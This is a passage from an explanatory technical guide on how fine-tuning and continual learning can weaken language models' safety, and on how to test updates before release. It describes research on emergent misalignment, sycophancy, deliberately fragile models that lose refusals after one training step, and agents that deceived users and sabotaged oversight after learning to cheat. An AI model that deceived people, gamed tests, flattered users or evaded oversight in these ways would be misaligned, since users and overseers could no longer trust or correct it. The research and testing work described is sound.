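If a model loses its refusals in the same way it forgets an earlier task, methods that prevent forgetting should protect them. Alssum, Itani and colleagues tested this idea in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless but similar in appearance. They then trained a LoRA adapter on one of three harmless tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered afterwards,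 with its accuracy on the new task in brackets.

| | School mathematics | Judging film reviews | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |

DER and A-GEM both keep a small store of safety examples, equal to 5 per cent of the new training data. DER also stores the scores that the model gave to each possible token before the new training. It replays the examples during training and adds a penalty for any change in those scores:

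loss = loss on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

A-GEM uses the stored examples only to check the direction of each step. It computes one gradient for the new task, g, and another for the safety examples, s. If their overlap is negative, a step that improves the task would weaken the refusals, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

new g = g − (overlap of g and s / overlap of s with itself) × s

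Suppose g is (3, 1) and s is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, and the dot product of s with itself is 2. The new gradient is g − (−2/2)s = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), whose dot product with s is zero. The step still improves the task but, to a first approximation, does not change the refusals.

EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for refusals, much as FisherEdit does for general predictions, and it stores no examples. It protected refusals far less well on mathematics.

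Replay can also make a model too cautious. In a harder test, a tenth of the training data was harmful. DER still held harmful answers to 2 to 6 per cent, but the model refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1 per cent after standard fine-tuning. A pharmacist dealing with a suspected overdose, for example, may have to ask how much of drug K is fatal, and a refusal could delay them.

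DER also worked on two other small models: 7 per cent of Mistral's answers and 4 per cent of Gemma's were harmful, compared with 84 and 79 per cent after standard fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues tested only one round of new training, so their results don't show whether replay keeps working over a long series of updates.

### Bad code and bad behaviour

Besides weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, training can lead it to give harmful answers to innocent questions, as Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplies code with security flaws that the user did not ask for and is not warned about. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published study, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about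 20 per cent of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The team called this emergent misalignment.

The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, with thousands of examples and a persistent change to the model. It involved neither test-time training nor model editing.

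*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that helped to narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's answer implies bad intentions.

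Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in areas far from code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. When the team mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were wrong, compared with three-quarters for insecure code.

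The health result is more worrying for a pharmacy that trains a model on its own records. However, the pharmacy's errors would be accidental, whereas the researchers had a model write wrong answers on purpose. A few outdated doses would also make up far less than a quarter of the data.

### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to characters the model learned from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the concepts active in GPT-4o before and after the harmful training. One concept, normally active in quotations from morally questionable characters, had become more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the concept because a villainous character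 would give such advice. The model then picks up the character's other habits too, a side effect like those in the two-weight predictor.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, which fits this view. But erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard one.

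Both processes may occur together. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training of four open-weight models strengthened concepts related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened concepts related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. The team searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful concepts and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

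Neither account explains why learning to write bad code also changes the model's other behaviour. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises one proposal, that general misalignment is easier to learn because it takes a smaller change to the weights than misbehaviour confined to one subject and is a more stable solution.

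### Remedies and what they can hide

Light retraining removes much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 training steps on secure code, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, the same number of steps reduced the share to 0.5 per cent. In a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fall all the way back to their original level.

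Kaczér and colleagues compared remedies applied during the harmful training. The first column below gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harmful medical advice. The second shows whether the model could still learn a harmless but unfamiliar task under the same remedy, in this case arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped. Each figure comes from a single run.

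| Remedy | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless examples | 4.4 | 28.5 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 36.1 |

The KL penalty discourages any change in the model's predictions, including changes a new task requires. It did not hinder learning to answer questions in Faroese, but it might prevent the pharmacy's model from learning a shorthand that gives familiar abbreviations new meanings. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal state during training, so that training need not shift the weights in that direction. It worked well here but failed with reinforcement learning, where it eliminated the gains in mathematics. With an inoculation prompt, developers tell the model during training that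 bad behaviour is expected, then leave the prompt out afterwards.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing in selected harmless examples, which need make up only 5 per cent of the data. To choose them, software measures how well an aligned model and several misaligned ones predict each answer:

score = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

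An answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores 0.5, while one that both kinds of model predict equally well scores 0 and would do little to keep the model aligned. The method also excludes refusals, because including too many led to incoherent answers.

However, a low rate of misaligned answers can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With up to 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they asked the same questions in a format that resembled the coding tasks, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time. The harmless examples had suppressed the misbehaviour in some contexts, but it persisted in others.

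Retraining afterwards worked better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate in the code-like format was 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate on the standard questions. After inoculation, misbehaviour also returned when instructions were worded like the ones used in training, even with some that had the opposite meaning.

The same method revealed a flaw in one of the original controls, in which models were trained on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 trained this way looked well behaved on the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled its training data, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Stating a legitimate purpose therefore reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it.

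### Whether brief updates could do the same

Emergent misalignment would carry over to test-time training only if the training data showed the assistant itself behaving badly. Worked examples with wrong answers could do this, as could an agent's record of its own shortcuts, but a patient's file does not, because it is text for the model to read. Majority voting carries a related risk because it reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. The title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points to a similar problem with training meant to make a model's behaviour more consistent.

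A brief update would also have to change the model enough to cause emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues note that other researchers have produced it with the smallest possible LoRA adapters in only a few layers, so using a small adapter is no protection. A small number of steps may also be enough. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in only 35 steps, and they saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps on harmless text written by people. That last result is the closest to a brief update, but the model also became less coherent in general, which a user would be more likely to notice.

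Finally, the update would have to last beyond the answer it was made for, which a reset prevents. The risk is greater for systems that keep learning from rewards, as Cursor's Composer does between releases. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived users and sabotaged attempts to oversee them more often. Composer's broken tool calls were a mild form of such cheating.

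## Testing an updated model before release

An update can succeed at its own task and still damage the model's knowledge of related facts, its unrelated abilities or its refusals, so developers have to test for each kind of damage separately before release. The procedure below suits any persistent update.

1. Freeze the candidate. Save the exact version that would go into service, including its adapter, document store, system prompt and settings. Write down the result that each later check must reach.
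2. Check the target, using questions that played no part in building the update.
3. Check the near neighbours of the change, meaning similar subjects and other questions about the same subject.
4. Check unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic and general knowledge.
5. Check refusals and honesty.
6. Compare the updated model with the base model answer by answer, on the same questions.
7. Decide by the thresholds from step 1. If any check fails, the version already in service stays there.

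The results hold only for the frozen version, so a model that goes on learning needs further safeguards.

Freezing one candidate also prevents a team from testing many versions on the same questions and releasing one that may have passed by luck. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a team with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the limit it had set. In 97.5 per cent of trials, at least one candidate passed and the team released a harmful update. A stricter threshold for each candidate cut this to 3 per cent.

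### Scoring the target check

Many published tests of editing use teacher forcing, in which software feeds the model the correct answer so far and scores only its next token. Suppose an edit should change a dose from "40 mg" to "30 mg", but the edited model would still write "40 mg". The software marks the number wrong, then supplies "30", and the model correctly continues with "mg". The edit scores 50 per cent, even though a pharmacist using the model would still read the old dose.

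Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring had inflated results. They took real questions that a model had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers, one at a time. In a realistic test on Llama 2, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual scoring.

Teacher forcing explains only part of that drop. The team also changed the features of the test one at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

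| | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| The model writes freely, with no teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer, replacing a count of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0 |

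Free generation alone lowered ROME's score by 8 points and WISE's by 25. Letting answers continue past the length of the correct one lowered scores even more for every editor except GRACE. The usual tests cut answers at that length, which hides any errors that follow. If the correct answer is "30 mg", an edited model that writes "30 mg, or 40 mg in adults" would pass. Yang and colleagues found many errors past the cutoff, including repetition, irrelevant remarks and false statements. Newer work has begun to adopt the stricter standard, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as one of its core measures.

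Free-text answers are harder to score. The simplest method searches the text for the expected words, and Pohl and colleagues checked it by reading 200 answers themselves. In one case, the question was where the politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked, and the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote that he had worked in the Italian Parliament and was born in Rome, and the word search marked the answer correct because it mentioned Rome. Such false matches were more common in answers longer than about 30 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model used as a judge agreed with the human readers slightly more often than the word search did, although the sample was small.

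The rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output can affect its score more than the update does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only this rule, and one model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent on the same output. Testers should therefore freeze the scoring software along with the candidate model, and have someone who knows the subject mark a sample of answers by hand.

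The wording of the questions needs as much care as the scoring. Besides rewordings and cases, the target check should include negated and true-or-false versions, which revealed failures in many of the edits that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Neighbours and unrelated abilities

The usual locality tests compare the edited model's answers with an answer key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that tests should instead compare the edited model with the same model before the edit. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in one batch. The edited model preferred the old answer to the new one on 87.7 per cent of neighbouring questions, down only slightly from 89.3 per cent before the edits, but its most likely next token after the question stayed the same in only 76.8 per cent of cases.

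On a second dataset, the usual score rose after editing, from 38.5 to 43.4 per cent, while fewer than half of the most likely next tokens stayed the same. An answer key can mislead in this way when it doesn't match the model's original answers. Before editing, Llama 3's answers agreed with that dataset's key on only about a third of the questions. The new measure also has a weakness: it compares only one token, so it counts a harmless change of wording as a change. It works best for finding answers that a tester should read.

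Some tests of abilities unrelated to an update miss the damage it causes. Pohl and colleagues tested edited models on six groups of general language tasks, and scores on most of them barely differed from the unedited model's. Side effects were clear only on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. After LoRA training on 16 or more facts at once, perplexity on LAMBADA reached the millions. Both models in the study were old and small, so these two tasks may not be the most sensitive ones for current models. Testers can identify sensitive tasks by running them on a deliberately overtrained version of the updated model.

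### Rare failures

The check on refusals should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, common misconceptions, and questions in which the user insists on a wrong answer. Some of these prompts should use the format of the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can still misbehave on prompts in that format after it has stopped misbehaving on others.

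If an updated model passes a test of 300 independent prompts with no failures, the result rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 per cent. A model that fails on 1 per cent of prompts has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, chance of passing all 300. At 1,000 requests a day, a failure rate just below 1 per cent would still mean nearly ten failures a day. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts. Three hundred rewordings of one request don't count as 300 independent prompts, because the model is likely to treat them all alike.

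It takes even more prompts to notice that a rare failure has become more common. Suppose the base model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the updated one on 2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each model needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 prompts

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent chance. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where the updated model repeats every failure of the base model and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 prompts are enough. A team that can run only 300 prompts can still do the check, but it should not report that the failure rate is unchanged.

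### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update was ordinary further training of a shared model, not test-time training or model editing. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. More test prompts would not have helped, because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

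OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a reason to test the combined changes even when each has passed separately.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the user trial, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward had trained the model to get.

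OpenAI had recognised the problem by the Sunday after the release. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. A smaller organisation can do something similar by specifying in step 1 that a named tester may stop a release without quantitative evidence.

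### Comparing answer by answer

Two versions of a model can have the same score and still behave differently. For example, the base model and the updated one could both answer 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, even though 50 answers changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

| | Updated model right | Updated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 750 | 50 |
| Base model wrong | 50 | 150 |

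The two versions differ on 100 questions, but the total score doesn't show this. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed models, whose developers store the weights less precisely to save memory. Singh later collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right.

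Some scores flip even when the model has not been updated. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3 per cent of the scores flipped. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4 to 2.8 per cent flipped. These flips come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A team should therefore run the base model twice to learn how many flips to expect without an update.

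The direction of the flips shows whether the model got worse. If it did not, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Kübler and colleagues check this with a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. With 65 losses and 35 gains among 1,000 questions, accuracy falls 3 points, from 80 to 77 per cent. If gains and losses were equally likely, 65 or more of the 100 flips would be losses only 0.2 per cent of the time, so the drop is almost certainly real. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a probability of about 5 per cent, which is borderline.

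With enough questions, the method can detect small losses. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, it flagged a drop of 0.79 points as significant on the 8-billion-parameter model and one of about 0.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter model. It found no significant drop in a version in which 8.7 per cent of the scores had flipped, because gains and losses balanced. The individual losses are still worth reading in such a case, since they may include a dose that the model used to get right.

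### Deciding by thresholds

An updated model can perform worse than the original even when a test finds no significant loss. Small tests rarely detect a loss, so if a team releases whenever it detects none, testing less makes release more likely. It is safer to require evidence that any loss is smaller than a limit set beforehand.

In the example with 50 flips each way, the measured difference is zero, with a standard error of √100 / 1,000, or 1 percentage point. At 95 per cent confidence, the updated model is at most 1.645 × 1 ≈ 1.6 points worse. The model passes if the team has allowed a loss of 2 points, but not if the team has allowed only 1.

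Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with 32 groups of 512 questions each. The update was slightly worse than the limit in one group and an improvement in the others. The rule "release unless we detect harm" approved the update in 99.7 per cent of trials, and the stricter rule approved it in 2.6 per cent. The stricter rule requires every group to pass, so it needs no extra correction for the number of groups when there is a single frozen candidate. However, it often rejects good updates. When the team tried the procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old version every time because there were too few test images to show that the new one was safe. They have not yet shown that the procedure works well for large language models.

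A formula from Singh helps to plan the number of questions. If a share f of answers will flip and the allowed loss is m, a model that is truly as good as the old one has an 80 per cent chance of passing with

(1.645 + 0.84)² × f / m² questions

With 10 per cent flips and a limit of 2 points, this comes to about 1,550 questions. Halving the limit to 1 point quadruples the number. Singh uses the formula to show that two models are equal within 2 points in both directions, but for that purpose 1,550 questions give only about a 60 per cent chance of passing. An 80 per cent chance would take roughly 2,140.

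An organisation that approves updates every week may also want to know how many of its accepted updates are real improvements. *BRIDGE* (2026) is a rule for accepting or rejecting updates, designed around the share of false improvements over many decisions. Its developers evaluated the rule on past clinical data.

### The pharmacy's test

The pharmacy's candidate is the model with its new shorthand adapter and a document store that contains the 30 mg limit for drug K. The staff freeze the candidate and write down the following thresholds. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own.

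| Check | Prompts | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| New notes in the shorthand | 300 | At least 285 read correctly |
| Cases about the dose of drug K | 300 | No wrong dose |
| Other drugs' limits, other facts about drug K, notes in plain English | 1,000 | At most 2 points worse than the base model, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Arithmetic and general medicine | 1,000 | The same |
| Harmful requests | 300 | No harmful answer that the base model refused to give |
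| Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how much of drug K is fatal | 300 | No new refusals |
| A user insists that the limit is still 40 mg | 300 | The model never agrees |

The dose cases include reworded questions, negated questions and sums, such as working out how much more a patient may take after 20 mg. The model writes full answers, and a pharmacist marks every one that mentions a dose. Software can generate most of the neighbour questions from the hospital's drug list. Other wards' requests run without the adapter, so the only check they need is that the adapter is off.

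Four of the checks allow no failures. An update that fails once in a thousand prompts on each of them would pass all four only 30 per cent of the time (0.999¹²⁰⁰). The pharmacy may accept so strict a limit for wrong doses but allow a few new refusals. It has to set the limits before it sees the results.

Suppose the neighbour check ends with 50 flips each way and passes. On arithmetic and general medicine, 55 answers get worse and 45 get better. This split is not unusual under the coin test, since a fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses 18 per cent of the time. But the updated model scored 1 point lower and could be as much as 2.6 points worse, so the check fails and the old version stays in use.

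The staff can read the 55 lost answers, change the training and test again, using new questions because the old ones have now influenced the update. If the next candidate's true accuracy equals the base model's, it has an 80 per cent chance of passing a test of about 1,550 questions. If its true accuracy is 1 point lower, it is still within the limit, but it would need about 6,200 questions to have the same chance of passing.

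## Why tests at release do not cover later versions

The pharmacy's tests cover one frozen version of its model. Suppose a supplier instead gave each of 10,000 users an adapter that kept learning from that user's work. Detecting a rise in one kind of failure from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 prompts per version, so testing every adapter once would take about 23 million prompts. If the adapters updated every day, the supplier would have to repeat the tests daily.

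The results would also be hard to act on, because a test at the 5 per cent level flags about one in 20 unchanged versions. If none of the 10,000 adapters had changed, about 250 would still seem to have got worse and another 250 better. The supplier could test a random sample, but if it found nothing wrong with 300 adapters, it could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 100 of the 10,000 were faulty.

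In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) describes two larger hypothetical cases of continual learning, in which a system keeps changing through use after its release. If every Fortune 500 company had its own model that updated every minute, there would be 720,000 versions a day, and testing each with 2,300 prompts would take about 1.7 billion prompts. If half of the world's adults had a personal assistant that learned about their lives, one round of tests on these roughly 3 billion assistants would take about 7 trillion prompts.

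Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. If a model learns from the test questions or from feedback on its answers, it may adapt to the tests without becoming safer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing a copy with learning switched off. Chan also suggests checks that take fewer resources, such as classifiers that screen answers during use, and metamorphic tests, which check whether answers stay the same when they should. For example, a nurse and a pharmacist should get the same limit for drug K, so the test needs no new answer key when the limit changes. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied these checks to continual learning, and expects that they will not be enough.

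### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it learns more about attacks than the evaluators measured. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so a model that trains on user satisfaction learns to give in whenever someone objects. It might also learn to be more cautious when a prompt looks like a test.

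This can happen without an attacker. In the pharmacy, staff who ask how much of drug K is fatal nearly always need the answer for a patient. If the model learns from their complaints about refusals, it could also become more willing to answer the rare person who means harm.

The example is hypothetical, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. Cursor comes close to it with Composer, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. All users share each version, so the company has at most about five a day to test, but testing becomes unmanageable when every user's model learns separately.

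### Same answers, different gradients

Even unlimited questions at release would leave a gap. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, start from a list of undesirable question-answer pairs, such as a harmful request paired with working instructions. They define two properties:

- A model is aligned before an update if it never gives an answer on the list.
- It is robustly aligned for a particular set of training data if it still gives none of those answers after one gradient step on the data, whatever the step size.

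Their theorem states that the first property does not guarantee the second. Under mild mathematical conditions, this holds for any list and any training data, including harmless data. The theorem also states that no test based only on a model's answers can establish the second property, however many questions the test uses.

Tests at release do not cover later versions because different weights can compute the same function but have different gradients. For example, a model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1, the output always equals the input, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two versions. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both versions are then trained for one step of size 0.1 on the input 1, with a target of 2, the weight of 10 in the second version causes a large change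 in the weight of 0.1.

| | Weights before | Output for 3, before | Weights after | Output for 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 3.63 |
| Second version | 10 and 0.1 | 3 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 33.03 |

A larger network has many more ways to rearrange its weights without changing its answers. Bakman and colleagues prove that, in some of these arrangements, a single harmless training step makes the model give an answer on the list. The number of such hidden answers can grow in proportion to the size of the layer that holds them. The proof uses a simplified network in which only the last two layers are trained.

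To test whether language models can behave this way, the team deliberately built fragile versions of two small models. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, before and after one training step on harmless data. That data was either everyday instructions (Alpaca or Dolly) or school mathematics (GSM8K), and the team had used none of these examples to build the fragile versions.

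| | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, ordinary | 85.2 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the training step, the fragile version of Mistral scored as safer than the ordinary one, so a buyer comparing the two scores would have chosen it. Other versions, built to hide private information, revealed none of it at first but all of it after one training step on the Alpaca dataset.

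A buyer could run a trial update on a copy of the model and then test it. A trial update on everyday instructions would have exposed both fragile models, but one on school mathematics would have missed most of the problem. Trial updates therefore need to use the kind of data that the model will learn from after deployment.

Bakman and colleagues claim only that someone can build such a model, not that ordinary training produces one. Some of their fragile models' answers also differed from the originals', so a broad enough test might have told them apart. The ordinary models changed far less, though calling them stable, as the paper does, is a slight overstatement. Mistral lost more than six points on AdvBench after one step on Dolly or GSM8K, which is more than chance would usually produce with 500 prompts.

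The theorem covers only tests of a model's answers, so it does not rule out inspecting the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the parts of a network that produce refusals remain intact after each update. This check could run after every batch of training and might detect damage before the answers change. But current methods for finding these parts assume a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track those parts during training.

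### Testing how a model changes

If nobody can test every version, evaluators could instead study how versions tend to develop, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose in their paper on continual learning. They distinguish three levels of learning according to what changes.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A nurse corrects the model during a conversation |
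| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | The model saves the correction in a file |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parts of the system | Across sessions | The correction automatically becomes training data for an adapter |

A system can combine all three levels. One-off fine-tuning and new releases are not continual learning in this sense, because a person decides on each one. The pharmacy's shorthand adapter is therefore not at the third level as long as the staff approve every update.

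At each level, what a system can do and what it tends to do may both change with experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the path of these changes a trajectory. Some of the changes are hard to foresee. In one case they cite, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

In the first part of the two-part proposal, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox before release. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch learning off, test each copy's abilities and refusals, and then let it continue. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often ordinary use leads to them.

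The sandbox records would then be used to train a second model, the monitor. The monitor would use a system's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast the results of later tests, such as whether harmful answers will exceed 1 per cent within a month. Each forecast would also have to include a measure of its certainty. After release, the supplier could use the forecasts to decide which of the 10,000 adapters to test first.

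This is still a plan. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe one working example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its prompt. This example works at the first level, where the weights stay fixed.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

Forecasts may fail because small differences can grow. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the gap between two nearly identical states grows exponentially. Suppose two copies of a model differ by one part in a million and each update doubles the gap. After 20 updates the gap is about a million times larger, and the state of one copy is a poor guide to the state of the other. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten updates.

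A system may also have several stable end states, called attractors. Majority-vote training on a question with two possible answers has two. With a large sample, a model that starts out right 51 per cent of the time moves towards always being right, while one that starts at 49 per cent moves towards always being wrong. If every sandbox run started above 50 per cent, evaluators would see only the good outcome.

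One pair of diverging runs proves sensitivity, and one run can reveal a new end state, but no number of runs can rule out sensitivity or new end states elsewhere. An attacker can also search for inputs that lead to behaviour the sandbox missed. Nobody yet knows how common either obstacle is in language models, but the uneven damage that Luo and colleagues found is a reason for caution. An evaluator who picked six of their 24 source texts at random would have had a 29 per cent chance of missing all four that led to large losses.

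Developers may be able to make systems easier to forecast by using contractive update rules, which shrink the differences between copies of a system. If every update halved the gap between two copies, small errors in measuring the starting state would soon stop mattering. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.

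Responding to objections to their plan, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that filtering a model's output is not enough. Filters will still catch clearly harmful text, but may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. Developers already explore possible behaviour by attacking their models and fine-tuning test copies. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar to theirs, but point out that these tests leave out the conditions a system will encounter in use. In older research on online learning, evaluators could test a system fully after each step because it had a few well-defined tasks. A general-purpose model that learns separately for each user has too many tasks and versions to test fully after each update.

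Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that perhaps no general-purpose system can avoid both obstacles, and argue that only experiments on existing systems can settle the question. That is a good reason to try the method, but not yet a reason for a hospital to rely on it.

### Predicted changes in goals

Some researchers predict that a system which keeps learning could come to pursue different goals. Subramani, Arike and colleagues make this case, mostly by argument and analogy, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways a system's goals could change.

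The first prediction concerns generalisation from data that nobody has vetted. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. A model that keeps learning after release trains on whatever data its job supplies, and its objective becomes doing well at that job. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. Subramani and colleagues expect some jobs to have similar effects on models. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. This prediction has the most support of the three, because experiments have shown that narrow training can weaken refusals and cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas.

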